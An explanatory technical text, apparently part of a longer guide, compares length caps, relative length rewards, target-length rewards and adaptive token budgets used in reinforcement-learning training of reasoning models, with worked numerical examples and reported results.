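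In a second run, they replaced the interruptions with DAPO's formula, using a cap of 14,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000. Each run used 16,000 GPU-hours. The penalty did not improve performance. They estimated the accuracy that each version of their method would eventually reach by fitting a curve to its results on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The estimates were about the same for all versions, including the one with the length penalty, within a margin of 2 percentage points.

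Their penalty is a version of DAPO's that applies only to correct answers. B still loses half a point, but D gets −1, the same as C, so stopping early doesn't raise the reward for a wrong answer. The result therefore concerns a gentler rule than DAPO's, with no extra penalty for truncation.

The cap's length mattered more than the choice between these two methods. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the estimated performance ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%, but training needed more than four times as much compute to reach half of its eventual gain. Du and colleagues also got better results with higher caps. Their model scored 73.5% on the 2025 AIME after training with a cap of 32,000 tokens, 79.9% with 64,000 and 82.8% with 128,000.

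Khatri and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often responses reach the limit. In their runs with 768 responses per batch, training usually became unstable when truncation reached 10 to 15%, and performance did not recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of the run. They excluded truncated responses from the batch, so a high truncation rate left fewer responses to learn from. That could cause the instability, but a model that is already deteriorating may also ramble and reach the limit more often, and the runs don't show which explanation is correct.

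Interruptions don't prevent every truncation, because a model can keep reasoning after the phrase. With a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, truncation stayed below 2%. Khatri and colleagues think this is partly because larger models more reliably follow the instruction to stop.

### Using the cap to shorten responses

A developer who wants shorter responses can lower the cap. *ThinkPrune* (2025) does this over several rounds of reinforcement learning. Each round has a length limit, and the training code discards any thought or answer still unfinished at that limit. The next round starts from the resulting model with a tighter limit.

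In the running example, a cap of 16,384 tokens truncates B, which was otherwise correct. If truncated responses count as wrong, B's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58 and A's rises to +1.73. The update now favours A, the shorter of the two originally correct responses, although the reward still has no length term. All correct responses under 16,384 tokens receive the same reward, so there is no incentive to shorten them further until the next round.

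Lowering the cap in one step could remove the training signal. With a cap of 3,000 tokens, A, B and D would be truncated and C would still be wrong, so every response would get −1 and every advantage would be 0. Lowering the cap gradually makes it likely that some correct responses fit under each new limit, and the model can learn from those. Similarly, the length penalty in the parity experiment described earlier worked only once the model could already solve the task in fewer steps.

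*ThinkPrune* reports a good trade-off between performance and length, and concludes that its method removes redundant steps while keeping the key parts of the reasoning. A staged cap is easier to set than a per-token penalty, because the developer chooses a length directly instead of searching for a weight that produces it. But the same limit applies to every problem, so a cap that leaves plenty of room for an easy problem may rule out the only solution the model can find to a hard one.

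The soft penalty can serve the same purpose if the buffer starts early enough. In *ReSPO*, Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at a cap of 8,192. They state that the penalty is meant to encourage concise responses without cutting them off at 4,096. The four projects used essentially the same formula with very different settings.

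| Work | Penalty starts at | Cap | Share of permitted length with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues (correct answers only) | 12,000 | 14,000 | 14% |
| *DAPO* | 16,384 | 20,480 | 20% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,096 | 8,192 | 50% |
| He and colleagues | 1,024 | 3,072 | 67% |

### Caps and penalties in released models

According to Khatri and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.1V and Qwen3 used interruptions, while those of MiniMax-M1 and Mistral's Magistral used length penalties. All four models date from 2025.

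DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without a length term, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a more recent pair of DeepSeek models, describes using length limits to let users choose how much the models reason. Both models offer three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained each level with its own length penalty and its own context window, the maximum amount of text the model can work with at once, so the levels produce reasoning of different lengths.

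## Rewards for being shorter than other answers

Some developers compare each response with the model's other responses to the same problem and reward the shorter ones, instead of setting a length in advance. A 6,000-token response then gains reward if the others took 10,000 tokens and loses reward if they took 3,000.

### The length reward in Kimi k1.5

The best-known version comes from *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. During reinforcement learning the model's responses grew much longer. Accuracy improved as well, but the Kimi team wanted to limit the cost and noted that people often dislike overthinking. For each problem, the training code samples several responses, finds the shortest and the longest, and gives each response the score

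$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{\text{length}_i-\text{shortest}}{\text{longest}-\text{shortest}}.$$

(Here $\lambda_i$ is the score of a single response; earlier sections used $\lambda$ for the weight of a penalty.) The length reward is $\lambda_i$ for a correct answer and $\min(0,\lambda_i)$ for a wrong one. If all the responses have the same length, each gets a length reward of zero. The code multiplies the length reward by a weight $w$ and adds the result to a task reward of 1 or 0.

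The table applies this to the four responses from the running example, with $w=1$. The last column gives each reward minus the group's mean, as in Kimi's algorithm, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Response | Score λ | Length reward | Total reward | Total minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, 4,000) | +0.35 | +0.35 | 1.35 | +0.98 |
| B (correct, 18,432) | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0.61 | +0.24 |
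| C (wrong, 1,000) | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |
| D (wrong, 20,480) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.86 |

C is the shortest response but gets no bonus, because a wrong answer can only lose reward for its length. D is also wrong and does lose reward, so only the bonus depends on correctness. If all four answers were wrong, those in the longer half of the range would still score below the others, and the update would favour shorter wrong answers. C also lowers A's reward. If C had been 4,000 tokens long, A would have tied for shortest and earned the full +0.5.

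A correct answer earns at least $1-0.5w$ and a wrong one at most 0, so every correct answer outscores every wrong one as long as $w$ is below 2. Lucky guesses are still a risk, since a short correct guess earns the highest reward. The Kimi team had removed many guessable questions for a different reason, to avoid rewarding bad reasoning. They left out multiple-choice and true/false questions, and any question that a model could answer within eight attempts without reasoning.

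### Delaying the penalty, and training a short version

In preliminary experiments, the length reward could slow early training. The Kimi team therefore started with the task reward alone and later added the length reward at a constant weight. They call this a gradual warm-up, although they describe adding the reward in one step. The delay makes sense given the parity experiment, in which a length penalty worked only on a model that had already learned shorter chains.

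Moonshot also trained a separate short-answer model in a phase called long2short. After the main training run, the team picked the model that best balanced performance and token use, then trained it further with the same length reward and a much lower length cap. The resulting model scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over eight runs, and used an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The report gives scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was trained to write long reasoning.

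The full-length Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%. The gap of about 17 points doesn't precisely measure how much the shortening lowered the score, because the team chose the starting model partly for its token efficiency, and that model may not be the one that scored 77.5%.

The team also tried three methods that take less compute. One averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short one. Another fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct response out of eight. The third trained it on pairs in which the shortest correct response was preferred. Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the tokens used. But it combined the length reward with a lower cap on response length, so the comparison doesn't show how much the length reward contributed.

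### A reward that moves with the model

A per-token penalty always gives the same response the same score, whereas Kimi's reward depends on the lengths of the other responses in the group. Response A earns +0.35 in the example. If the model improves until its four attempts take 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, the same response will be the longest in its group and earn −0.5.

The invariance theorem compares policies under a reward that depends only on the prompt and the response, so it doesn't apply directly. Averaging a response's length reward over all the groups in which the response might appear would give a definite value, but that value would change with every update to the policy.

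The average reward also stops measuring brevity. If a policy that is always correct halves the length of all its responses, the shortest response in each group still gets +0.5, the longest still gets −0.5, and those in between keep their scores. The average reward does not change, even though every update pushed towards shorter responses, because the optimiser credits a response for its own score but doesn't penalise it for lowering the scores of others. A developer who watches only the reward curve will miss the change in length.

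The pressure to be shorter can increase as responses get shorter. Among correct responses, each extra token lowers the reward by $w/(\text{longest}-\text{shortest})$. With $w=1$, this is 1/19,480 in the example, or about 0.00005, the same as the per-token penalty used in earlier sections. If the gap between the longest and shortest responses later shrinks to 2,000 tokens, each extra token lowers the reward by about ten times as much. The pressure ends only when all the lengths are identical or when shorter responses are wrong often enough to cancel the gain.

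The earlier model of accuracy, $p(L)=1-e^{-L/\tau}$, gives a rough idea of where that second limit lies. Suppose the range of lengths in a group always equals the average length $L$, for example from $L/2$ to $3L/2$. To keep things simple, charge every response $w/L$ per token, whether it is right or wrong. The gain from shortening then balances the loss of accuracy when

$$\frac{L}{\tau}\,e^{-L/\tau}=w.$$

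With $w=0.2$, the balance is at a length of about $2.54\tau$, where accuracy is 92% for any $\tau$. The easy problem therefore settles at about 5,100 tokens and the hard one at about 20,300. The fixed penalty of 0.0001 per token gave 80% accuracy on the easy problem and only 20% on the hard one. A relative reward is attractive mainly because it compares each response with others to the same problem, which are also long when the problem needs long reasoning.

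However, the left side of the equation never exceeds about 0.37. With a larger $w$, no length balances the two forces, and responses shrink to nothing. This also happens at $w=0.2$ if the range of lengths narrows to less than about half the average. Real training is more complicated, but the model shows how training with a relative reward could work well for a while and then collapse without any change to the settings.

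### Arora and Zanette's gated version

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, developed a similar reward at about the same time. Theirs is fully gated, and it compares a response only with the correct responses to the same prompt. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct response $y$ earns

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y|-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right),$$

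where the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses' lengths. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

With $\alpha=0.2$, A earns 0.95 and B earns 0.85. When a group has only two correct responses, their lengths are always exactly one standard deviation from their mean. A and B would therefore still earn 0.95 and 0.85 if B were only one token longer than A.

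Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under their objective is always correct if every prompt has a correct response and the model can represent any distribution over responses. Length then only breaks ties between correct responses, which is the harmless case described earlier. Real models don't meet the second condition, however. The proof also uses a fixed function of length, while the reward used in training depends on the lengths of the policy's current responses.

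They trained two small reasoning models for about 100 steps, with eight responses per problem. For the 7-billion-parameter model, $\alpha=0.1$ reduced the average response on MATH-500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%. On the 2024 AIME, $\alpha=0.2$ reduced it from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%. The length term did not cause all of this reduction, because responses also got shorter in a run with $\alpha=0$. Compared with that run, $\alpha=0.2$ used 22% fewer tokens on the AIME and 77% fewer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, so the model shortened its responses most where more of the text was unnecessary. With $\alpha=0.4$ accuracy dropped further, probably because lengths fell too quickly for the model to adapt.

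### How normalisation cancels the coefficient

Arora and Zanette subtract an average from the reward but, like the Kimi team, don't divide by the standard deviation. They call this decision highly critical.

Suppose four correct responses have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the penalty is $c$ per token. The average response loses $5{,}000c$, so the rewards differ from their mean by $+3{,}000c$, $+1{,}000c$, $-1{,}000c$ and $-3{,}000c$. Their standard deviation is about $2{,}236c$. GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation, which cancels $c$, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive $c$. If a developer finds the penalty too harsh, making it a hundred times smaller has no effect on this group, and only setting it to zero would change the advantages.

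Arora and Zanette derive the same result for their own reward. If every response in a group is correct and the rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the shortest response gets an advantage of $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, whatever $\alpha$ is. When they trained with the division by the standard deviation, response length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

The cancellation is complete only when correctness is the same throughout the group. The next table also covers the case where the 8,000-token response is wrong and earns 0, with the penalty applied only to correct responses.

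| Group and penalty per token | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, 0.00001 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All correct, 0.00005 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Longest is wrong, 0.00001 | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.53 | −1.73 |
| Longest is wrong, 0.00005 | +0.85 | +0.57 | +0.28 | −1.70 |

In the mixed group, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between right and wrong answers, so the smaller penalty has a much smaller effect. In the all-correct group, a 6,000-token response gets a negative advantage even under the smaller penalty.

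All-correct groups also become more common as the model's accuracy rises. With eight responses per problem, they make up 17% of groups when the model is right 80% of the time and 66% when it is right 95% of the time. The length term therefore gains influence during training even if its coefficient stays fixed.

DAPO discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, which are the groups where dividing by the standard deviation completely cancels the length reward's coefficient. The coefficient therefore matters in every group that remains, although the division can still magnify its effect. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the standard deviation due to correctness alone is about 0.24, so length differences count roughly four times as much as they would without the division. A drawback of discarding the all-correct groups is that training no longer pushes the model to shorten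 its responses to problems it always solves, where redundant reasoning is probably most common.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, keep GRPO's division and change the reward. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, multiplies the task reward $R$ by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R_i=\frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell},$$

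where $\ell_i$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the whole group. For reasoning tasks they use $\alpha=0.33$. In the running example the average is 10,978 tokens, so A earns 0.89, B earns 0.64, and C and D earn 0. The advantages are +1.29, +0.66, −0.97 and −0.97.

The argument for multiplying is that if the length term is added instead, the model can earn reward for a short answer that doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that multiplying is equivalent to correctness gating when the task reward is right-or-wrong. It does something gating can't when the task reward is a continuous score, as in chat training, where there is no clear line between correct and incorrect answers. The score must not be negative. With DAPO's −1 for wrong answers, C would earn −0.97 and D −0.62, so the formula would favor longer wrong answers.

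GR3 also differs from Arora and Zanette's rule in dividing by the average length, which doesn't approach zero when the responses become similar in length. Their rule divides by the standard deviation of the lengths, so near the average an extra token lowers the reward by about $\alpha/4$ divided by the standard deviation. With $\alpha=0.2$, that is 0.00005 if the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens and 0.001 if it is 50. Responses to easy problems tend to have similar lengths, and Li and colleagues argue that the larger penalty per token makes the model shorten them far too much.

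Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ during a short trial phase. They take the largest value for which a fully correct response of average length would still have a non-negative advantage in nearly every group, for example 99.9% of them. Groups in which every response is correct can't meet this condition unless all the lengths are the same. With the four correct responses above, a 5,000-token response would earn 0.752, below the mean reward of 0.761. Li and colleagues therefore discard all-correct groups, as DAPO does.

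The next table compares their method with plain GRPO, both starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

These results are strong against the most important baseline. On LiveCodeBench, however, the same model scored 41.6% with GR3 and 42.4% with GRPO, so "without trade-offs" is slightly too strong, though GR3 used about a third fewer tokens. The results also depend on the coefficient. With $\alpha=1$, a smaller model's responses became much shorter but its accuracy improved less, while values below 0.33 mostly made responses longer.

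The comparison with other length rewards is less convincing. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's reward and report 60.5% on MATH-500 after 800 steps, against 88.7% for GR3. But they say all their experiments used the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette had warned against, and they trained for eight times as long as Arora and Zanette did. In a second run, they reduced the coefficient twentyfold, from 0.2 to 0.01, and the average response grew by only 7%, from 1,265 to 1,349 tokens, as one would expect if the division was cancelling most of the coefficient's effect.

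Kimi's reward did even worse. Training collapsed, and Li and colleagues left out the results. They blame adding a length term without gating, and Kimi's rule does penalise long wrong answers. But Kimi's own algorithm, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the failure may come from combining its reward with GRPO. This combination has become a common baseline. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), for example, compares against a penalty normalised by the shortest and longest responses in a GRPO group.

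### Computing a separate advantage for length

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, leave both rewards alone and change how they enter the advantage. Their starting point is a gated reward of $1-\gamma\ell$ for a correct response of $\ell$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction $\rho$ of the group is correct, and the correct responses have an average length of $\bar\ell_C$, a correct response's reward exceeds the group mean by

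$$(1-\rho)-\gamma\,(\ell-\rho\,\bar\ell_C).$$

The formula compares $\ell$ with $\rho\,\bar\ell_C$ instead of $\bar\ell_C$. In the running example, the correct responses average 11,216 tokens, but the comparison length is 5,608. A correct response of 8,000 tokens would count as long even though it is shorter than the average correct one. Peng and colleagues call this dilution and argue that it penalizes correct responses too heavily, especially on hard problems.

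The algebra is right, but the shift is the same for every correct response in the group, so it doesn't change how the update ranks them against each other. It does reduce their advantage over wrong responses, which is inevitable when correct answers lose reward.

Their remedy is to compute one advantage for correctness and another for length, and to combine them afterwards:

$$\mathrm{adv}_i=\mathrm{adv}_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta\,\rho\,\big(s_i-\text{mean of the other correct responses' } s\big).$$

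The first term is the response's task reward minus the average task reward of the other responses in the group. The score $s_i$ is Arora and Zanette's $\sigma$ term, again computed among correct responses only, and wrong responses have no length term. With $\beta=0.2$, A gets +0.71, B gets +0.62, and C and D get −0.67 each.

The result isn't divided by a standard deviation, so $\beta$ still controls the size of the length term when every response in a group is correct. The four correct responses of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens get about +0.08, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.08, and doubling $\beta$ doubles these numbers. The factor $\rho$ weakens the length term on problems that the model rarely solves. If 2 of 16 responses are correct, the term has an eighth of its full strength. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests another penalty, ALP, whose strength also depends on the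 accuracy for each prompt.

The score still divides by the spread of the lengths, so Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. Four correct responses of 2,000, 2,001, 2,002 and 2,003 tokens would get the same advantages as the four above.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on two 1.5-billion-parameter models with four sets of mathematics problems. The first model averaged 68.5% accuracy, compared with 68.1% after training without a length term, and its responses were 19% shorter. The second averaged 72.2%, compared with 72.5%, and its responses were 26% shorter. Ordinary GRPO with a linear length penalty did much worse on easy problems. It cut the first model's responses on GSM8K from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On the 2025 AIME, the same run cut length by only 16%. This pattern fits the cancellation, since all-correct groups come mostly from easy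 problems.

They also removed each part of the method in turn.

| Version | AIME 2025 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.5% | 9,616 | 86.2% | 3,248 |
| Without the factor ρ | 21.9% | 8,992 | 86.3% | 3,044 |
| Without separate advantages | 25.4% | 11,111 | 86.5% | 3,973 |

Scaling by $\rho$ seems to help on hard problems, although 4.6 points on the AIME is about one and a half problems out of 30. The last row doesn't fit the account of dilution very well. If mixing the two rewards punished correct answers too heavily for their length, the mixed version should have produced shorter responses, but it produced longer ones. Peng and colleagues say this is because dilution *weakens* the length signal, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that dilution exaggerates the penalty. Computing the advantages separately may still be useful, because it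 lets the developer set the strength of the length term directly.

### A token budget in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a later Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, trained partly by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. According to a published summary of the paper, Moonshot kept the optimisation method from k1.5 and enforced a token limit on each response that depended on the type of task. Unlike k1.5's length reward, this limit doesn't tighten as the model's responses get shorter.

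## Length targets and token budgets as part of the task

A developer can also let the user set the length in the prompt. But the prompt alone doesn't reliably control the length if the model has never trained on such requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on grade-school maths problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy was about the same at every budget.

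### L1 and its two rewards

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to follow requests for a given response length. Its method, Length Controlled Policy Optimization (LCPO), adds a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem and scores the response partly on its length. The same problem with two different targets counts as two prompts, so the best response to one may be a poor one for the other.

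LCPO has two forms. LCPO-Exact rewards a response of $n$ tokens for being correct and for landing on the target $n^*$:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n^*-n|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. LCPO-Max treats the target as an upper limit:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big),$$

where clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Aggarwal and Welleck set $\alpha$ to 0.0003 in the exact form. The table uses that value for both forms and scores the four responses from the running example under two requests.

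| Response | Exact, 4,000 | Exact, 18,432 | Max, 4,000 | Max, 18,432 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, 4,000) | 1.00 | −3.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B (correct, 18,432) | −3.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C (wrong, 1,000) | −0.90 | −5.23 | 0 | 0 |
| D (wrong, 20,480) | −4.94 | −0.61 | 0 | 0 |

When the request changes, the best response changes from A to B under the exact form but remains A under LCPO-Max, because a higher limit doesn't require a longer response.

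Despite its name, LCPO-Max does more than set a maximum length, because its reward trades accuracy for brevity even within the token limit. A correct response exactly at the limit receives a reward of 0.5, and one that is 1,667 tokens shorter receives 1. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a policy that is right 60% of the time in 2,333 tokens therefore averages a higher reward (0.60) than one that is always right in 4,000 tokens (0.50).

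### When a wrong answer outscores a correct one

With a target of 4,000 tokens, the exact form gives the wrong answer C a higher reward than the correct answer B. Under GRPO, C's advantage is about +0.50 and B's is −0.57, so the update makes C more likely. In general, a correct answer that misses the target by more than $1/0.0003$, or about 3,300 tokens, gets a lower reward than a wrong answer that hits it.

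L1's own training mostly ruled this out. Aggarwal and Welleck drew targets uniformly between 100 and 4,000 tokens and capped the context at about 4,000 tokens, so B could not have occurred. A response could miss by more than 3,300 tokens only if it ran nearly to the cap when the target was below about 700, or ended within a few hundred tokens when the target was above 3,300. Roughly one target in six falls in each of these ranges, and even there only extreme responses miss by that much.

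The length term still dominates well inside this range. Missing the target by another 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so it raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. In the earlier model of accuracy, $p(L)=1-e^{-L/\tau}$, exceeding a target above about 1,230 tokens never raises the expected reward, however hard the problem is, so the policy writes the length the prompt asks for.

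A developer who allows longer targets has to reconsider $\alpha$. Naver's released model *HyperCLOVA X THINK* was trained with both of L1's rewards, and its technical report (2025) gives budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.0003, a correct 10,000-token answer to a request for 16,384 tokens would receive a reward of −0.92, while a wrong answer of the requested length would receive 0.

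### How well L1 works

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model for 700 steps with the exact reward, then for another 120 with LCPO-Max, and tested it with targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens. They compared the trained model, L1, with S1, which controls length without further training by cutting the reasoning off or inserting the word "Wait" to prolong it. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1's.

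S1 is a weak baseline at those lengths because it often stops the model in the middle of its reasoning. A better baseline is the same starting model trained with a 4,000-token context and no length term. L1-Exact scored about 1% below that baseline, and L1-Max matched it. L1-Max also often matched or beat L1-Exact with as little as half the tokens.

On maths problems, the average length was within about 3% of the target. This understates how far individual responses missed it, because responses that are too long offset responses that are too short. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the largest budgets. Lengths were further from the target on unfamiliar material, with an average error of about 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge.

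### Padding

The exact form penalizes outputs that are shorter than the target as well as those that are longer. If the prompt asks for 4,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 1,000, it earns a reward of 0.1, but it would earn 1 if it added 3,000 tokens of filler. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model to match the target even when fewer tokens would do.

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this happens. On the MATH benchmark, L1-Exact averaged 3,734 tokens with 82.6% accuracy, while the model it was trained from averaged 3,019 tokens with 85.9% accuracy. L1-Max scored 83.5% with 1,912 tokens. Across four benchmarks of very different difficulty, L1-Exact's average length stayed between about 3,700 and 4,100 tokens, while the starting model's ranged from 3,000 to 8,100.

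Some of the extra length is useful. L1's accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of length, and words associated with checking and self-correction are about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones. A long target can help on a hard problem, but on an easy one the model still has to write enough to reach it, which also affects how much a reader can learn from the reasoning.

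Whether padding counts as a failure depends on what the length is for. If a user asks for a 500-word essay, the length is part of the task, and a 200-word essay is a worse response. But people limit a chain of thought to save money and time, so a user who allows 4,000 tokens loses nothing if the answer arrives after 1,000. Because the two-sided penalty also applies below the target, it rewards the model for padding its reasoning up to 4,000 tokens, which wastes the money and time the limit was meant to save. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, likewise argue that a maximum is often more useful in practice than an exact length.

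LCPO-Exact can still be useful as a training stage. Naver used it for about 300 steps to teach length control, then switched to LCPO-Max for about 100 steps to remove unnecessary reasoning. L1 was trained in the same order.

Other designs reduce the incentive to pad. *BudgetThinker* (2025) divides the difference between the response's length and the budget by the budget, and penalises going over much more than falling short. Zhang, Huang and colleagues replace the numerical budget with a choice of short, moderate or long. With a maximum of 4,096 tokens, a correct answer to a "short" request loses 0.3 only if it exceeds 1,024 tokens, so a quick correct answer never gains from extra text. A correct answer that exceeds the limit still outscores every wrong answer.

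### An average budget and the price of a token

If cost is the real concern, a developer can state it directly as a constraint. Let $R$ be the task reward, $L$ the length of a response and $B$ the budget. Liu, Zhao and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[L]\le B,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The budget applies to the average, so a long response to one problem can be offset by short responses to others.

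The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge for the scarce resource and adjust the price until demand meets the limit. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R-\lambda\left(\frac{L}{B}-1\right)\right],$$

so each token costs $\lambda/B$. After each batch, the training code raises $\lambda$ if the average response was over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average was under. The developer chooses a budget, and training finds the price that enforces it.

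Suppose half the prompts are the easy problem from the earlier model ($\tau=2{,}000$) and half are the hard one ($\tau=8{,}000$). A penalty of 0.0001 per token led to about 3,200 tokens on the easy problem and 1,800 on the hard one, an average of 2,500. An average budget of 2,500 tokens therefore produces the same policy as that penalty, including its 20% accuracy on the hard problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that an average budget lets the model use more tokens on difficult problems. In this example, the best policy does so only if the budget is above about 3,700 tokens. Below that, it uses more tokens on the easy problem, where they raise accuracy more.

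Their method, LACONIC, changes the standard recipe in two ways. A cost that is linear in length rewards every cut whenever $\lambda$ is positive, and in their tests it drove the model towards extremely short responses. They therefore charge only for the part of a response beyond the budget:

$$\text{cost}=\max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right).$$

They also cap $\lambda$ at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. If the task reward is 1 or 0, a correct answer then never scores below a wrong one. For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.

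The one-sided penalty partly defeats the purpose of averaging. It penalises a 3,000-token solution to a hard problem but gives the model no credit for solving an easy one in 500 tokens. The penalty disappears once the batch average stays under budget for long enough, because $\lambda$ then falls to zero. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, making the penalty one-sided lowers the task reward by at most $B/L_{\max}$ compared with the best policy that meets the budget. With these numbers, the bound allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the practical case for the method depends on its experiments.

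They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that L1 started from, with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The table shows average results on four maths benchmarks for their method and others.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% |
| GRPO, no length term | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 25.1% |
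| *ThinkPrune* | 49.7% | 2,819 | 35.0% |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% |

LACONIC halved the length of responses and lost less than a point on average, but it lost 4 points on the AIME, where the starting model's responses were longest. It did slightly better than *ThinkPrune*, which only tightens a cap in stages. Its average of 2,462 tokens is also above the budget, which applied to the training problems, so responses to other problems can exceed it.

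*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar adjustable length penalty with a task reward of +1 or −1, then clips the total to that range. A wrong answer already has the minimum reward, so its length makes no difference and the clipping acts as correctness gating. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 63% fewer tokens on competition problems and gained 0.8 points of accuracy. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model lost 1 point with a target of 12,000 tokens and 5.5 points with a target of 8,000, so a tight budget can still reduce accuracy when the penalty is adjustable.

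They also trained versions with a fixed $\lambda$. At 12,000 tokens, the adjustable $\lambda$ gave accuracy 2.4 points higher on the smaller model and 1.1 points higher on the larger one, with shorter responses from both. At 8,000 tokens, the two versions were nearly identical. They tried only one fixed value in each setting, and a better choice might have eliminated the difference at 12,000 tokens too.

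### Letting accuracy set the price

A developer may know how much accuracy they can afford to lose but not what length that allows. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) turns the constraint round and minimises length subject to a performance threshold. The adaptive penalty of Su and Cardie, described earlier, follows the same logic. After each step, the training code sets the price per token, $\lambda$, to

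$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,(\text{acc}_t-\text{acc}_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_t$ is the accuracy on the current batch, $\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference accuracy and $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves. Their reference of 0.62 was the model's accuracy on the first training batch, so the model spends any later gain in accuracy on being shorter.

On five maths benchmarks, responses fell to less than half their previous length, and accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. Correct and wrong responses shrank in roughly the same proportion. Su and Cardie would have preferred larger cuts to the wrong ones, but the penalty per token was the same whether or not the response was correct.

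The penalty weight $\lambda$ has to fall quickly once shortening responses starts to hurt accuracy. Both $\lambda$ and $\eta$ began at 0.001, so a 10-point drop in accuracy lowered $\lambda$ by 0.0001 per step and would bring it to zero in ten steps. With $\eta=0.0001$ it would have taken a hundred steps, and training collapsed. With $\eta=0.01$, $\lambda$ fluctuated widely because accuracy measured on batches of only 64 problems was noisy, but training did not collapse.

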